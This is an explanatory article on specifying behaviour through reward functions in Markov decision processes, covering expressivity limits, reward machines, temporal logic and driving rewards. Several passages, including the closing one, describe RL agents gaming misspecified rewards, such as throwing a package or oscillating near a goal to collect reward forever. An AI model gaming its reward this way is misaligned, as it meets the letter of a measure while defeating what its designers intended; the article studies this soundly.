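# Specifying intended behaviour through reward design in Markov decision processes

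## What does it mean to specify behaviour with a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. Engineers have used this method to train walking robots, programs that play Go and chess, and controllers for cooling data centres. Anyone who wants an agent to do a particular task has to express that task as a reward function, and reward design is the work of finding one that produces the intended behaviour.

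Designers specify behaviour indirectly, through a reward function, because they rarely know the best behaviour in a form they could program directly, as Sorg explains in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), a doctoral dissertation on reward design. Finding that behaviour may take too much computation, or the designer may not know the environment well enough. It is often more robust to give the agent a goal and let it work out how to reach it, but the designer must then express the goal as a formula.

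### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting for that formula is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, a robot might have to cross a tiled garden to a door, with a flower bed lying across the shortest path. At each time step, the robot is in a *state* (here, the tile it stands on) and picks an *action* (a move to a neighbouring tile). A *transition* then takes it to its next state. The same action can lead to different states, since a wheel might slip and leave the robot where it was, so the MDP includes the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The robot receives a reward with each transition. An MDP consists of these states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, plus a discount factor introduced below.

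Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat "Markov" as a condition on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If the robot's battery limits how far it can go, the tile alone is not a sufficient state, but the tile together with the battery charge is. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state, not on earlier history. The robot can therefore lose points for standing on the flower bed now, but it can't lose extra points for a third visit unless the state includes a count of visits.

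A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting. For each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. One walk from the starting tile to the door is an *episode*, and the record of the states and actions along the way is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the total reward of the episode, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full, while at γ = 0.9 a reward that comes ten steps after the first counts for about 35% of its value. Tasks that go on forever generally need a γ below 1, because otherwise the sum can be infinite. For tasks that end, Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* recommends no discounting, partly because people do not judge outcomes that way and partly because the return is then easy to interpret. For example,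 with a reward of −1 per step until the goal, the return is the negative of the number of steps taken.

The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect, on average, from that state onwards. If the robot is five steps from the door, each step gives a reward of −1 and nothing is discounted, the value of its tile is −5. The next tile has a value of −4, and so on up to 0 at the door. Each value equals the expected reward for the next step plus the expected discounted value of the state that step leads to. Many learning algorithms use this relation to evaluate a single move without waiting for the episode to finish. A policy is optimal when no other policy achieves a higher value from any state. The algorithm searches for such a policy through experience, usually without knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

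Flowers appear nowhere in this machinery. If the designer cares about them, that care has to enter through the rewards.

### Intention, metric and reward

Specifying behaviour with a reward function involves three things that are easy to confuse but can differ. The *intended behaviour* is what the designer wants before writing anything formal, such as for a robot to go to the door and walk round the flower bed unless the detour adds more than ten steps. The *task metric*, M, is a score for the finished agent, such as the share of a hundred test walks that end at the door. A robot that reaches the door but tramples the flowers on every walk scores 100% on this metric. The *reward function*, R, is what the agent trains on.

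*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem with separate terms for an instruction, a reward function, and a score function that compares the trained agent's behaviour with the instruction. In one test case, a simulated humanoid is instructed to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it gently to a target. The benchmark's own success measure checks only whether the task's end state is reached. Trained with a reward from Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the reward code, the humanoid threw the package to the target, which satisfied the success measure but not the instruction.

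Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, call the difference between the intended and the learned behaviour the "behavioral gap". In their example, a four-legged robot instructed to trot may instead pull itself along on its front legs, dragging its hind legs, and still collect a high reward for moving forward. They compute their task metrics from the simulator's physical state, independently of the training reward. Without an independent measure, they could not detect the gap, because an agent's success at maximising R is not evidence that R specifies the intended behaviour.

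But M is also just a formula that someone chose. For the trot, Sadikoglu and colleagues report two scores: a video model's rating of the footage, and the product of measures of survival, speed tracking, foot coordination and smoothness. One older reward-writing system in their comparison scored 4.61 out of 5 on the first and 9.8% on the second. A product is low when any one factor is low, which may explain some of the difference, but anyone choosing between agents would still have to decide which score is closer to the intended meaning of "trot".

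Sometimes designers have not fully decided what behaviour they want. Sorg imagines designing a self-driving car with a penalty for crashing and a reward for arriving. The designer may be unsure whether to also penalise speeding, driving on the shoulder or changing lanes too often, and may decide about the shoulder only after watching the car drive on it.

### Two jobs for one function

In standard practice, a single reward function both defines the task and guides the learner. It defines the task because people judge the agent by how much reward it collects, and it guides the learner because the agent changes its behaviour in response to each reward. Sorg argues that using one function for both purposes causes confusion. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe the guiding role as laying "bread crumbs".

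*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes an experiment in which the reward function that led to the best behaviour differed from the measure used to judge that behaviour. The agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The measure, which the paper calls fitness and which corresponds to M, goes up by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The experiment tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and agents learned under each for 75,000 steps. The reward function that produced the highest fitness gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive rewards for not being hungry. A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 less when it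 was also thirsty, although fitness takes no account of thirst.

Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one had a thirst penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty also mattered, because too large a penalty made the agent drink so much that it ate too seldom. The penalty gave the agent information it would otherwise have had to work out from rare meals.

An agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan would not need the hint. According to Sorg, a separate guiding reward helps when the agent is limited, and the best choice of reward depends on those limits. Sorg describes a similar grid world in which a worm is worth 0.04 points to the designer and a fish is worth 1, but fishing takes much longer to learn. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward function produced an agent that lived almost entirely on worms. At 26,000 steps, the best one produced an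 agent that fished, even though the designer's values for worms and fish had not changed.

Researchers disagree about how to use this freedom in chess. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that also earns reward for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. In their view, the reward should convey what the designer wants, not how to get it. Sorg suggests instead that a bonus for capturing the queen might help the program learn, because wins and losses come so rarely. The two positions are compatible if the designer keeps the reward function used for training separate from the one that defines success. A queen bonus is a bad definition of success at chess, but it may be a good training aid as long as the designer still picks the program that wins the most games. By Knox's account, though, most reinforcement-learning problems in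 practice have just one reward function, which already includes such hints.

### The reward hypothesis

This approach rests on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which claims that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Sutton and Barto support it with cases where a suitable number is easy to find, such as −1 for every step spent in a maze, or +1 for each empty can a recycling robot collects. The hypothesis is about what rewards can represent, not whether a designer could work out the right ones.

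Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that an individual reward, such as "7", has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour that it represents. Knox makes the same point from an engineer's perspective. For a given starting point, a reward function and a discount factor rank all possible policies from highest to lowest expected return. Checking a reward function means comparing that ranking with one's own ranking of the policies.

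### The flower bed in numbers

Suppose each step costs the robot 1, each flower-bed tile it treads on costs a further w, and there is no discounting. On one particular map the direct route takes 3 steps, one of them on the bed, and the detour takes 5. The returns are:

- direct route: −3 − w
- detour: −5

The detour has the higher return when −5 > −3 − w, or w > 2. At w = 1, the direct route returns −4 and the detour returns −5, so the robot walks over the flowers. At w = 3, the direct route returns −6, so the robot takes the detour.

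The same comparison works on any map where the direct route crosses one tile of the bed. If the detour adds k steps, it adds k to the step penalty and avoids the bed penalty w, so the robot goes round exactly when w is greater than k. The designer wanted the robot to accept ten extra steps and refuse eleven, so w must be strictly between 10 and 11. A correct reward therefore exists for the stated intention, for example with w set to 10.5, and any other value in that range gives the same behaviour on these maps.

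The designer, though, was thinking about when a detour becomes silly, not about w, which is the penalty for one flower-bed tile, measured in steps. Converting the intention into w is easy here because the intention already contained a figure, but most intentions don't. Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman and co-authors on how hard it is to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall".

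Even when the figure is known, 10.5 is correct only in combination with several other choices. If the bed is two tiles wide, the penalty for crossing it is 21, and the robot will accept a detour of twenty extra steps. Discounting distorts the behaviour more. At γ = 0.9, on the map above with the flower bed at the second step, the direct route has a return of about −12.2 when w = 10.5, while a walk that never ends has a return of −10, because distant steps count for almost nothing. The robot would therefore walk for ever rather than cross the bed. Restoring the ten-step rule on that map would require a w between about 5.28 and 5.56, and a longer walk from the bed to the door would change this range again.

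Doubling every penalty doesn't change the ranking of the routes. Knox points out, however, that adding a constant to every reward is safe only when all trajectories have the same length. If we add 2 to the reward for each step here, every ordinary step has a reward of +1, and the best policy is to stay out on the paths and never go through the door.

Abel and colleagues split the designer's work into deciding what the task is and expressing it to the learner. The flower bed example raises two questions about the second step. The first is whether the behaviour can be written as a reward at all. In this example it can, but the same researchers proved that for some tasks no Markov reward exists. The second is who or what finds the numbers when a suitable reward does exist. The designer can choose them by thinking about the penalty for a tile, or an automatic procedure can train one robot after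 another and adjust w according to how each of them scores on M.

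## Which intended behaviours can no state-action reward express?

Suppose the garden robot works two shifts a day, morning and evening, and can either water or sweep in each. The gardener wants it to do each job once a day, in either order. This instruction is clear enough for a person to follow, but no reward that depends only on the shift and the job produces exactly this behaviour. The example is a version of the main one in the impossibility proof by Abel and colleagues.

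### Three definitions of a task

To show that no reward expresses a task, one first needs a definition of "task" that does not mention reward. Abel and colleagues use three:

- A set of acceptable policies. The designer sorts all deterministic policies, which have one fixed action for each state, into good and bad.
- An ordering of policies. The designer can rank some policies as excellent, some as tolerable and some as disastrous, and can leave some pairs unranked.
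- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. Here the designer judges what happened, not the rule behind it, and might prefer trajectories that reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or else reach a halfway point within twenty.

Naming only the best policy would leave out much of what people mean by a task. In a grid with a goal and a fire, an agent that walks into the fire and an agent that never leaves its starting tile both fail to reach the goal, but most designers would consider the first failure much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024) add in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so the designer also needs the reward to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

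A reward function *realises* a task when the values it produces, measured from the start state, satisfy the task's constraints. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, those policies must all have the same value, and every other policy must have a lower one. Under a looser definition, the acceptable policies can differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every other policy. If the task is an ordering of policies or trajectories, the policies' values or the trajectories' returns must follow the designer's order.

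The main theorem is that, for each of the three definitions, some environments have a task that no Markov reward realises. This is not true of every environment. If an environment has a single state, each deterministic policy is just one action, so the designer can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 to every good action and 0 to the rest. Abel and Ho's informal restatement, that every finite environment contains an inexpressible set of acceptable policies, is therefore too strong.

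### Why no reward works for the two shifts

Call watering job 1 and sweeping job 2, and write V(12) for the value of watering in the morning and sweeping in the evening. Policies 12 and 21 are good, while 11 and 22 are bad. Evening follows morning whatever the robot does, so its actions do not affect the next state. Every policy therefore goes through the same discounted number of mornings, M, and of evenings, E. If the two jobs earn m₁ and m₂ in the morning and e₁ and e₂ in the evening, the values are:

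- V(12) = M·m₁ + E·e₂
- V(21) = M·m₂ + E·e₁
- V(11) = M·m₁ + E·e₁
- V(22) = M·m₂ + E·e₂

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22)

Both good policies can beat both bad ones only if the left side is larger than the right, which no choice of rewards can achieve.

Some tasks can be realised under the looser definition but not the strict one. Suppose the gardener accepts anything except sweeping twice. If 12, 21 and 11 all have the same value, the same equation forces 22 to have that value too, so no reward can meet the strict definition. A reward of 1 for watering and 0 for sweeping meets the looser one, because it puts 22 below the other three.

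Abel and colleagues state that the task stays inexpressible for every choice of transition probabilities and every discount factor, so the difficulty does not come from the fixed alternation of the shifts. A standard result about MDPs explains why. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is better from at least one state and worse from none. Changing one action in 12 or 21 gives 11 or 22, which are both bad, so 12 and 21 must both be optimal. Both jobs are then optimal in both shifts, which makes 11 and 22 optimal as well.

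No reward can express "always move in the same direction", for the same reason. On a grid where the state is the robot's tile, the good policies are all-left, all-right, all-up and all-down. A reward that makes these four optimal also makes every mixture of them optimal, including policies that zigzag. The designer can express "always move left" by penalising every other move. The problem arises when any direction is acceptable but the robot must keep to the one it picks.

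Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for when some reward makes a given set of policies, and no others, optimal. The designer must be able to list the permitted actions for each state separately, so that a policy is good exactly when it takes only listed actions. A reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others then makes exactly the good policies optimal. The same-direction task fails this condition because all four moves would have to be on every tile's list, which would also permit a robot to wander at random. The condition also rules out any task that requires randomness. For example, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

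Abel and colleagues describe a less worrying failure, in which the designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state have the same value from the start state, so no reward can separate them by that measure. A designer who cares about such a state can add episodes that start there.

### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

For a small environment with known transition probabilities, a computer can settle whether a suitable reward exists. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards:

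V = Σ ρ(s, a) · R(s, a)

Here ρ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The environment and the policy determine ρ, so only the rewards are unknown, and requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in those rewards. Linear programming is a standard method for finding rewards that satisfy many such inequalities at once.

For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first calculates ρ for every good policy and for what Abel and colleagues call the fringe, the bad policies that differ from a good one in exactly one state. It then finds rewards that give all the good policies the same value and maximise the margin ε by which they beat every fringe policy. If the largest ε is above zero, those rewards realise the task; otherwise, no Markov reward does. The algorithm can ignore bad policies outside the fringe because a chain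 of one-state improvements leads from any of them to the optimal policy, and that chain must pass through a fringe policy before it reaches a good one.

For the two shifts, the fringe consists of 11 and 22. The constraints include V(12) ≥ V(11) + ε and V(21) ≥ V(22) + ε. Adding them gives

V(12) + V(21) ≥ V(11) + V(22) + 2ε

Since the two sums are equal, ε cannot be above zero, so the algorithm reports that no reward exists. Adding a shaping function that depends only on the current state and action cannot help, because a Markov reward plus such a function is still a Markov reward.

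The method is of limited use to a designer. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but that size includes the designer's list of policies, and a grid of 25 tiles with four moves has 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies. The designer also has to know the transition probabilities and which policies are good, but Sorg's reason for using rewards was that designers rarely know the best behaviour. If the rewards can take only a finite number of values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

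Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually of two policies each, and counted how many sets had a realising reward. They then varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the size of the sets, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed.

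In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the tasks. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets of good policies grew and as the policies in them became more different. This fits the shift example, where the two good policies disagree in every state. More tasks were expressible under the looser definition. But the tasks were random and the environments tiny, and people do not choose their intentions at random, so these shares are a poor guide to how often a designer will meet the problem in practice.

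A second experiment used a four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slip sideways. The researchers chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. Next to the fire, both policies steer the agent in a safe direction until a slip carries it forward. With the reward from the linear program, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, quickly learned to match one of the two policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close but settled on slightly different behaviour. The faster learning is expected, because the linear program's reward was designed from the acceptable policies.

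### When the environment changes

A reward that realises a task in one environment may not do so in another. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments that share their states and actions. The agent starts each episode in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2.

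In the first environment, an agent that does this settles in state 1, so the designer can reward being there. In the second, it settles in state 2, so the designer needs the opposite reward. A reward for states can express the task in each environment, but no single one works in both.

This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. A state-action reward can express the behaviour in the example by rewarding the two wanted actions directly. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for state-action rewards but do not prove it. When a single reward works in all the environments, they can find it by solving one linear program that combines the inequalities for each environment.

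Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give a numerical example closer to what designers actually do. The designer wants to maximise the chance that an agent reaches a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision with a table. Action 1 leads through a bad state to the goal. Action 2 normally leads to the goal without entering a bad state, but with probability p the agent gets stuck for ever in a different bad state. By the designer's standard, action 1 never succeeds and action 2 succeeds with probability 1 − p, so action 2 is the right choice for any p below 1.

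Now let the reward be +1 for reaching the goal and −r for every step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. The expected returns are:

- action 1: 0.8 − r
- action 2: 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

The 5 is the discounted number of steps in an endless stay, 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …. At p = 0.1, action 2 has the higher return whenever r is above 0.16. At p = 0.3, action 2 leads to 1.5 discounted bad steps on average, compared with one for action 1. Raising the penalty therefore lowers the return of action 2 more than that of action 1, and no positive r makes the agent choose correctly.

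The designer wanted to minimise the chance of any bad event, but the return adds up penalties, so it depends on the expected number of bad steps. Minimising either quantity leads to the same policy at p = 0.1, but to different policies at p = 0.3.

Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward function works at p = 0.3, but this is true only if all bad states carry the same penalty. A designer who knew the layout could set a penalty of 1 for the bad state on the first route and none elsewhere, so that action 1 returns −0.2 and action 2 returns 0.56. But this reward is specific to that layout and doesn't express the instruction itself, so the designer would have to work out a new reward for the next layout.

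### Balance, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate look at three broad classes of task and find that Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks in them. By their standard, a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies, including stochastic ones, in the same order as the task does. This is stricter than requiring only that the reward have the right optimal policy.

*Multi-objective* tasks combine several rewards. Say the robot tends two flower beds, each with its own reward, and the gardener judges it by whichever bed does worse. Watering only the first bed gives expected returns of 10 and 0, and watering only the second gives 0 and 10. Tossing a coin each time gives 5 and 5, which the gardener prefers. But under any single reward, the coin-tossing policy's expected return is the average of the other two, so it cannot be higher than both.

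If any Markov reward reproduces a ranking built from several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. Apart from degenerate cases, a Markov reward therefore cannot express a ranking that judges by the worst reward, gives one reward absolute priority over another, counts how many rewards reach a threshold, or maximises one reward while keeping another above a minimum. The weighted-sum result resembles economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

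In *risk-sensitive* tasks, the designer cares about more than the average return. A designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists often model this caution with a utility curve that flattens as the outcome grows. With a square root, for example, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

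To build that curve into the reward, the first 5 points would have to add 2.24 and the next 5 only about 0.93. The reward for the same step would then depend on how much the agent had already earned, which a Markov reward cannot do. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards put all trajectories in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, so one return cannot be a curved function of the other.

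The proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in the environment. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the history and the designer can sometimes build the curve into the reward.

*Modal* tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot may be told that it should always be able to return to the start. It never has to go back, but it must keep out of places that it could not leave, such as the bottom of a steep bank. On a known map, the designer can list those places and penalise them. More generally, every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in each particular environment, but no single ordinary reward is equivalent in all environments unless the modal condition makes no real difference.

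Skalse and Abate argue that a list of this kind defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, since the agent should be able to pursue a task in an environment that nobody has mapped. They also explain that designers might want modal instructions because, if a simulator underestimates some danger, a robot that avoids places near danger is likely to cope better in the real world than one that avoids only the danger itself.

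### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, provide a general test that covers many of these cases. They start from preferences over histories, which are finite records of what the agent observed and did, and over lotteries between histories, such as an even chance of one or another. Their theorem is that a Markov reward matches the preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of them come from the theory of rational choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

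- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

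Preferences that satisfy these four have a utility, u, for every history. A designer could then reward each step with the change in utility that it brings, but this reward might depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes that dependence. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same experience, t, in front of both. In terms of utilities, the axiom is:

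u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary with the experience. When it equals 1, the designer does not mind which of two equally likely futures the experience delays. When it is smaller, the experience shrinks the difference between the futures. The experience can never reverse the designer's preference between them.

The two shifts violate this axiom. Let A be an evening of sweeping and B an evening of watering. The gardener prefers A after a morning of watering and B after a morning of sweeping. u(A) − u(B) would have to be positive in the first case and negative in the second, so no state-action reward can express the task, even with a discount that varies from step to step.

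Limits on averages break independence instead. Imagine that the robot makes deliveries and that its expected damage must not exceed 1 per day. It can take three routes:

| Route | Expected deliveries | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 1 |
| Fast | 8 | 2 |

The designer prefers the middle route to the fast one, which exceeds the limit. Mixed evenly with the careful route, the middle route averages 3 deliveries and 0.5 damage, while the fast route averages 5 deliveries and 1 damage. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the designer prefers the one with the fast route, which makes more deliveries. Bowling and colleagues construct a reversal of this kind and show that such tasks also violate continuity. In the delivery example, adding any of the fast route to the middle one exceeds the limit, so no mixture of those two is exactly as good as the careful route.

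Completeness is the axiom philosophers are most likely to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that rewards can encode only goals whose outcomes are all comparable on a common scale. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that biological goals do not meet this condition. Evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, for different niches, and in their view there is no fact about which is better.

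This argument works better as a description of evolution than as an objection to reward design, because a designer with one robot eventually has to choose one policy for it. Still, if the designer cannot compare two outcomes, writing a reward commits them to a ranking they do not hold.

### Putting the history into the state

The main reply is that the designer chose the wrong state. If the gardener cares what the robot did in the morning, the evening state should include it. Abel and colleagues accept that their negative results depend on the Markov restriction. They defend studying it because they take the environment and its states as given, and because changing the states changes the problem the agent has to learn.

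The reply works for several of the tasks above. The robot with two shifts, for example, only needs to remember its morning job. The evening then splits into two states, "evening after watering" and "evening after sweeping", and the designer can reward the other job in each.

For the same-direction task, the state must also record the first move of the episode. The robot may choose any direction at the start, and after that the reward is 0 for repeating the first move and −1 for anything else. The designer can then list the permitted actions separately for "this tile, having started left" and "this tile, having started up", as the condition from Skalse and Abate requires. On a grid of 25 tiles, this takes 101 states, four for each tile plus one for the starting tile before the first move.

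In the example from Littman and colleagues, one bit of memory is enough to record whether the agent has entered a bad state. The designer can then give +1 only for reaching the goal without having entered one. Action 1 has an expected return of 0 and action 2 has 0.8(1 − p), which is higher for every p below 1. The designer no longer has to choose a penalty or know how likely the agent is to slip.

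Adding memory to the state also lets a reward express some risk-sensitive tasks. If the state includes the total earned so far, the reward for a step can be the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one. Bowling and colleagues describe a case where the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. A designer who strongly dislikes variation wants the agent to choose the other number, so that the total is always 1. An agent that remembers the first number can learn this from an ordinary reward.

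The drawback is that each independent yes-or-no fact the robot has to remember doubles the number of states. To remember which of ten flower beds it has visited, the robot needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of each tile, which turns 25 states into 25,600. Remembering its full history takes even more states, as ten steps with four possible moves already allow about a million sequences of moves. Unless the agent can generalise from one copy of a tile to another, it has to learn what to do in each copy separately.

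### Reward machines and temporal logic

Designers can limit this growth by storing only what the task needs. One way is to use a *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. This small automaton runs alongside the environment, moves between a few internal states when certain events occur, and gives rewards that depend on its current state. For "fetch the can, then water the roses", it could have one state until the robot has the can, another until the robot waters the roses, and a third once the task is finished. The agent observes both the machine's state and the environment's state, so the reward is again Markov over the combined state. The number of combined states is at most the number of environment states times the number of machine states.

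Another way is to write the task as a formula and have software build the memory from it. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The instruction to reach the goal without entering a bad state becomes "not bad until goal". In a survey of ways to represent goals, Abel and Ho class temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. Temporal logic still allows dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of values that many learning algorithms rely on.

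Standard LTL has a serious drawback for an agent that learns from experience, because a fixed number of trials can't always show whether an action satisfies a formula. If the task is to stay in a good state forever, an action that keeps the agent there with probability 1 per step satisfies the formula, but an action with a probability slightly below 1 does not, because it will eventually fail. No fixed number of trials is enough to distinguish 1 from every probability just below it.

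Littman and colleagues therefore propose geometric LTL, or GLTL, in which each temporal operator has a small, constant chance of expiring at every step. "Always" then means "until the operator expires", and a small error in the estimated probabilities causes only a small error in the estimated chance of success. They demonstrate GLTL on a grid of 25 cells, where the agent must reach a red cell without touching blue and then go to a green cell. This task is awkward for ordinary rewards because an agent given a positive reward for both red and green might stop at either. The memory that the formula requires increases the number of states from 25 to 98. On one map, the agent walks round a wall of blue cells to reach red, then cuts through the wall to reach green because the ban on blue has ended.

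As a side effect, the expiring operators tend to make an agent prefer quick solutions, because the risk that time runs out grows the longer it takes. The agent can end up choosing a fast route with some danger over a slow, safe one, so the designer has to consider the length of the task when choosing the expiry rate. Like the discount factor in the flower-bed example, the expiry rate affects behaviour but doesn't appear in the original instruction.

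A formula can also be correct and still too vague for an agent to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a system that tries to refine such formulas automatically. Its specification language, SpectRL, lets a designer ask an agent to reach a region, stay within safe states on the way, do one task after another, or do one of two tasks. Each specification corresponds to a graph whose edges are smaller tasks of the form "get from this region to that one safely", and the agent learns a policy for each edge.

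When the success rate on an edge is below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec uses the recorded trajectories to try four kinds of change, in this order:

1. Shrink the target region or the safe region, to leave out places that the agent did not reach or where it failed.
2. Add a waypoint in the middle.
3. Restrict the starting region to places from which the agent has succeeded.
4. Add a detour through another region that is already in the graph.

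Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any trajectory that satisfies the changed specification also satisfies the original. In a nine-room test, the target region included a trap, and removing the trap from the region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. On randomly generated 100-room maps, the success rate rose from about 20% to about 60%, while running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds.

These are clear improvements, although 60% is still far below the researchers' 99% threshold. The method also needs some successes to learn from. With a different base algorithm, which spread its exploration over all the edges at once, the agent never succeeded on several of them, so AutoSpec could not refine anything. The proof guarantees that the changed specification permits nothing that the original ruled out, but if the original permitted something the designer did not want, the changed one may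 permit it too.

### What memory cannot repair

Adding history to the state does not help with limits on averages, because such a limit applies across all possible outcomes and the history contains only the one that occurred. In the delivery example, the best policy is to toss a coin between the careful and fast routes. This averages 5 deliveries at exactly the permitted level of damage, compared with 4 for the middle route. But a single reward always has at least one deterministic optimal policy, and a mixture of two routes can never earn more than the better of the two.

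Hamidi and Deacon make the same distinction for animals. If the importance of food depends on how hungry the animal is, hunger can go into the state and a single reward is enough. If the animal has to gather food while keeping its overall risk of death within a budget, the best policy may be to forage half the time, at random. No single reward makes that policy the only optimal one.

An engineer can sometimes replace a limit on the average with a limit for each episode, such as "never cause more than 1 unit of damage in a day". If the state includes the damage so far, an ordinary reward can express this limit. But the new limit forbids a day with 2 units of damage even if the next day has none, so the designer has to decide whether it is close enough to the original intention.

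For a similar reason, memory is not enough to express modal tasks. A list of the places the robot has visited does not show which places it could get back from, so the agent has to learn that separately. Skalse and Abate outline a method in which the agent estimates, alongside its main task, how well it could return to the start from each state. The reward for the main task depends on this estimate and falls to zero where return is impossible. They have not yet implemented the method.

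For the other classes, researchers have built specialised algorithms, including ones that maximise a reward subject to a constraint, put several rewards in strict order of priority, or limit risk. An agent can therefore learn some behaviours that no single Markov reward expresses. But the designer has to recognise such a task before training starts, because an ordinary algorithm will optimise whatever reward it is given, even if that reward does not express the task.

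## Why do people write the wrong reward when a right one exists?

Even when some Markov reward would produce the intended behaviour, designers often write a different one. They have to put unlike things on one scale, foresee how small amounts per step add up over an episode, and predict what an algorithm will do to maximise the total. Self-driving cars are a good test case because almost anyone can tell that a safe drive is better than a crash. Many published driving rewards still rank the two incorrectly.

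### One scale for unlike things

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a driving reward might have to cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Some of these are hard to measure even on their own. If the designer measures progress as the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5, the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would certainly choose the second taxi.

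Combining the measures is even harder. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours lost to police and courts, or prison, and there is no obvious way to weigh these against each other. Money is one possible common unit. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. Knox and colleagues propose a driving reward in currency, but they knew of nobody who had trained a car with such a reward.

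Any outcome the designer forgets gets a weight of zero. If a reward covers progress but not comfort, the agent loses no reward by braking and accelerating hard. An outcome can also count twice, as when a reward penalises both collisions and repair costs.

### How small amounts add up

In an example from Knox, a car earns +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. Each number looks reasonable alone, but making four steps of progress and then crashing returns +3, while staying parked returns 0.

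In another of Knox's examples, an agent on a grid earns +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The agent can step away from the goal and back forever, earning +1 on every second move, so it collects more reward by never reaching the goal. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which DeepMind (2020) attributes to a badly specified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

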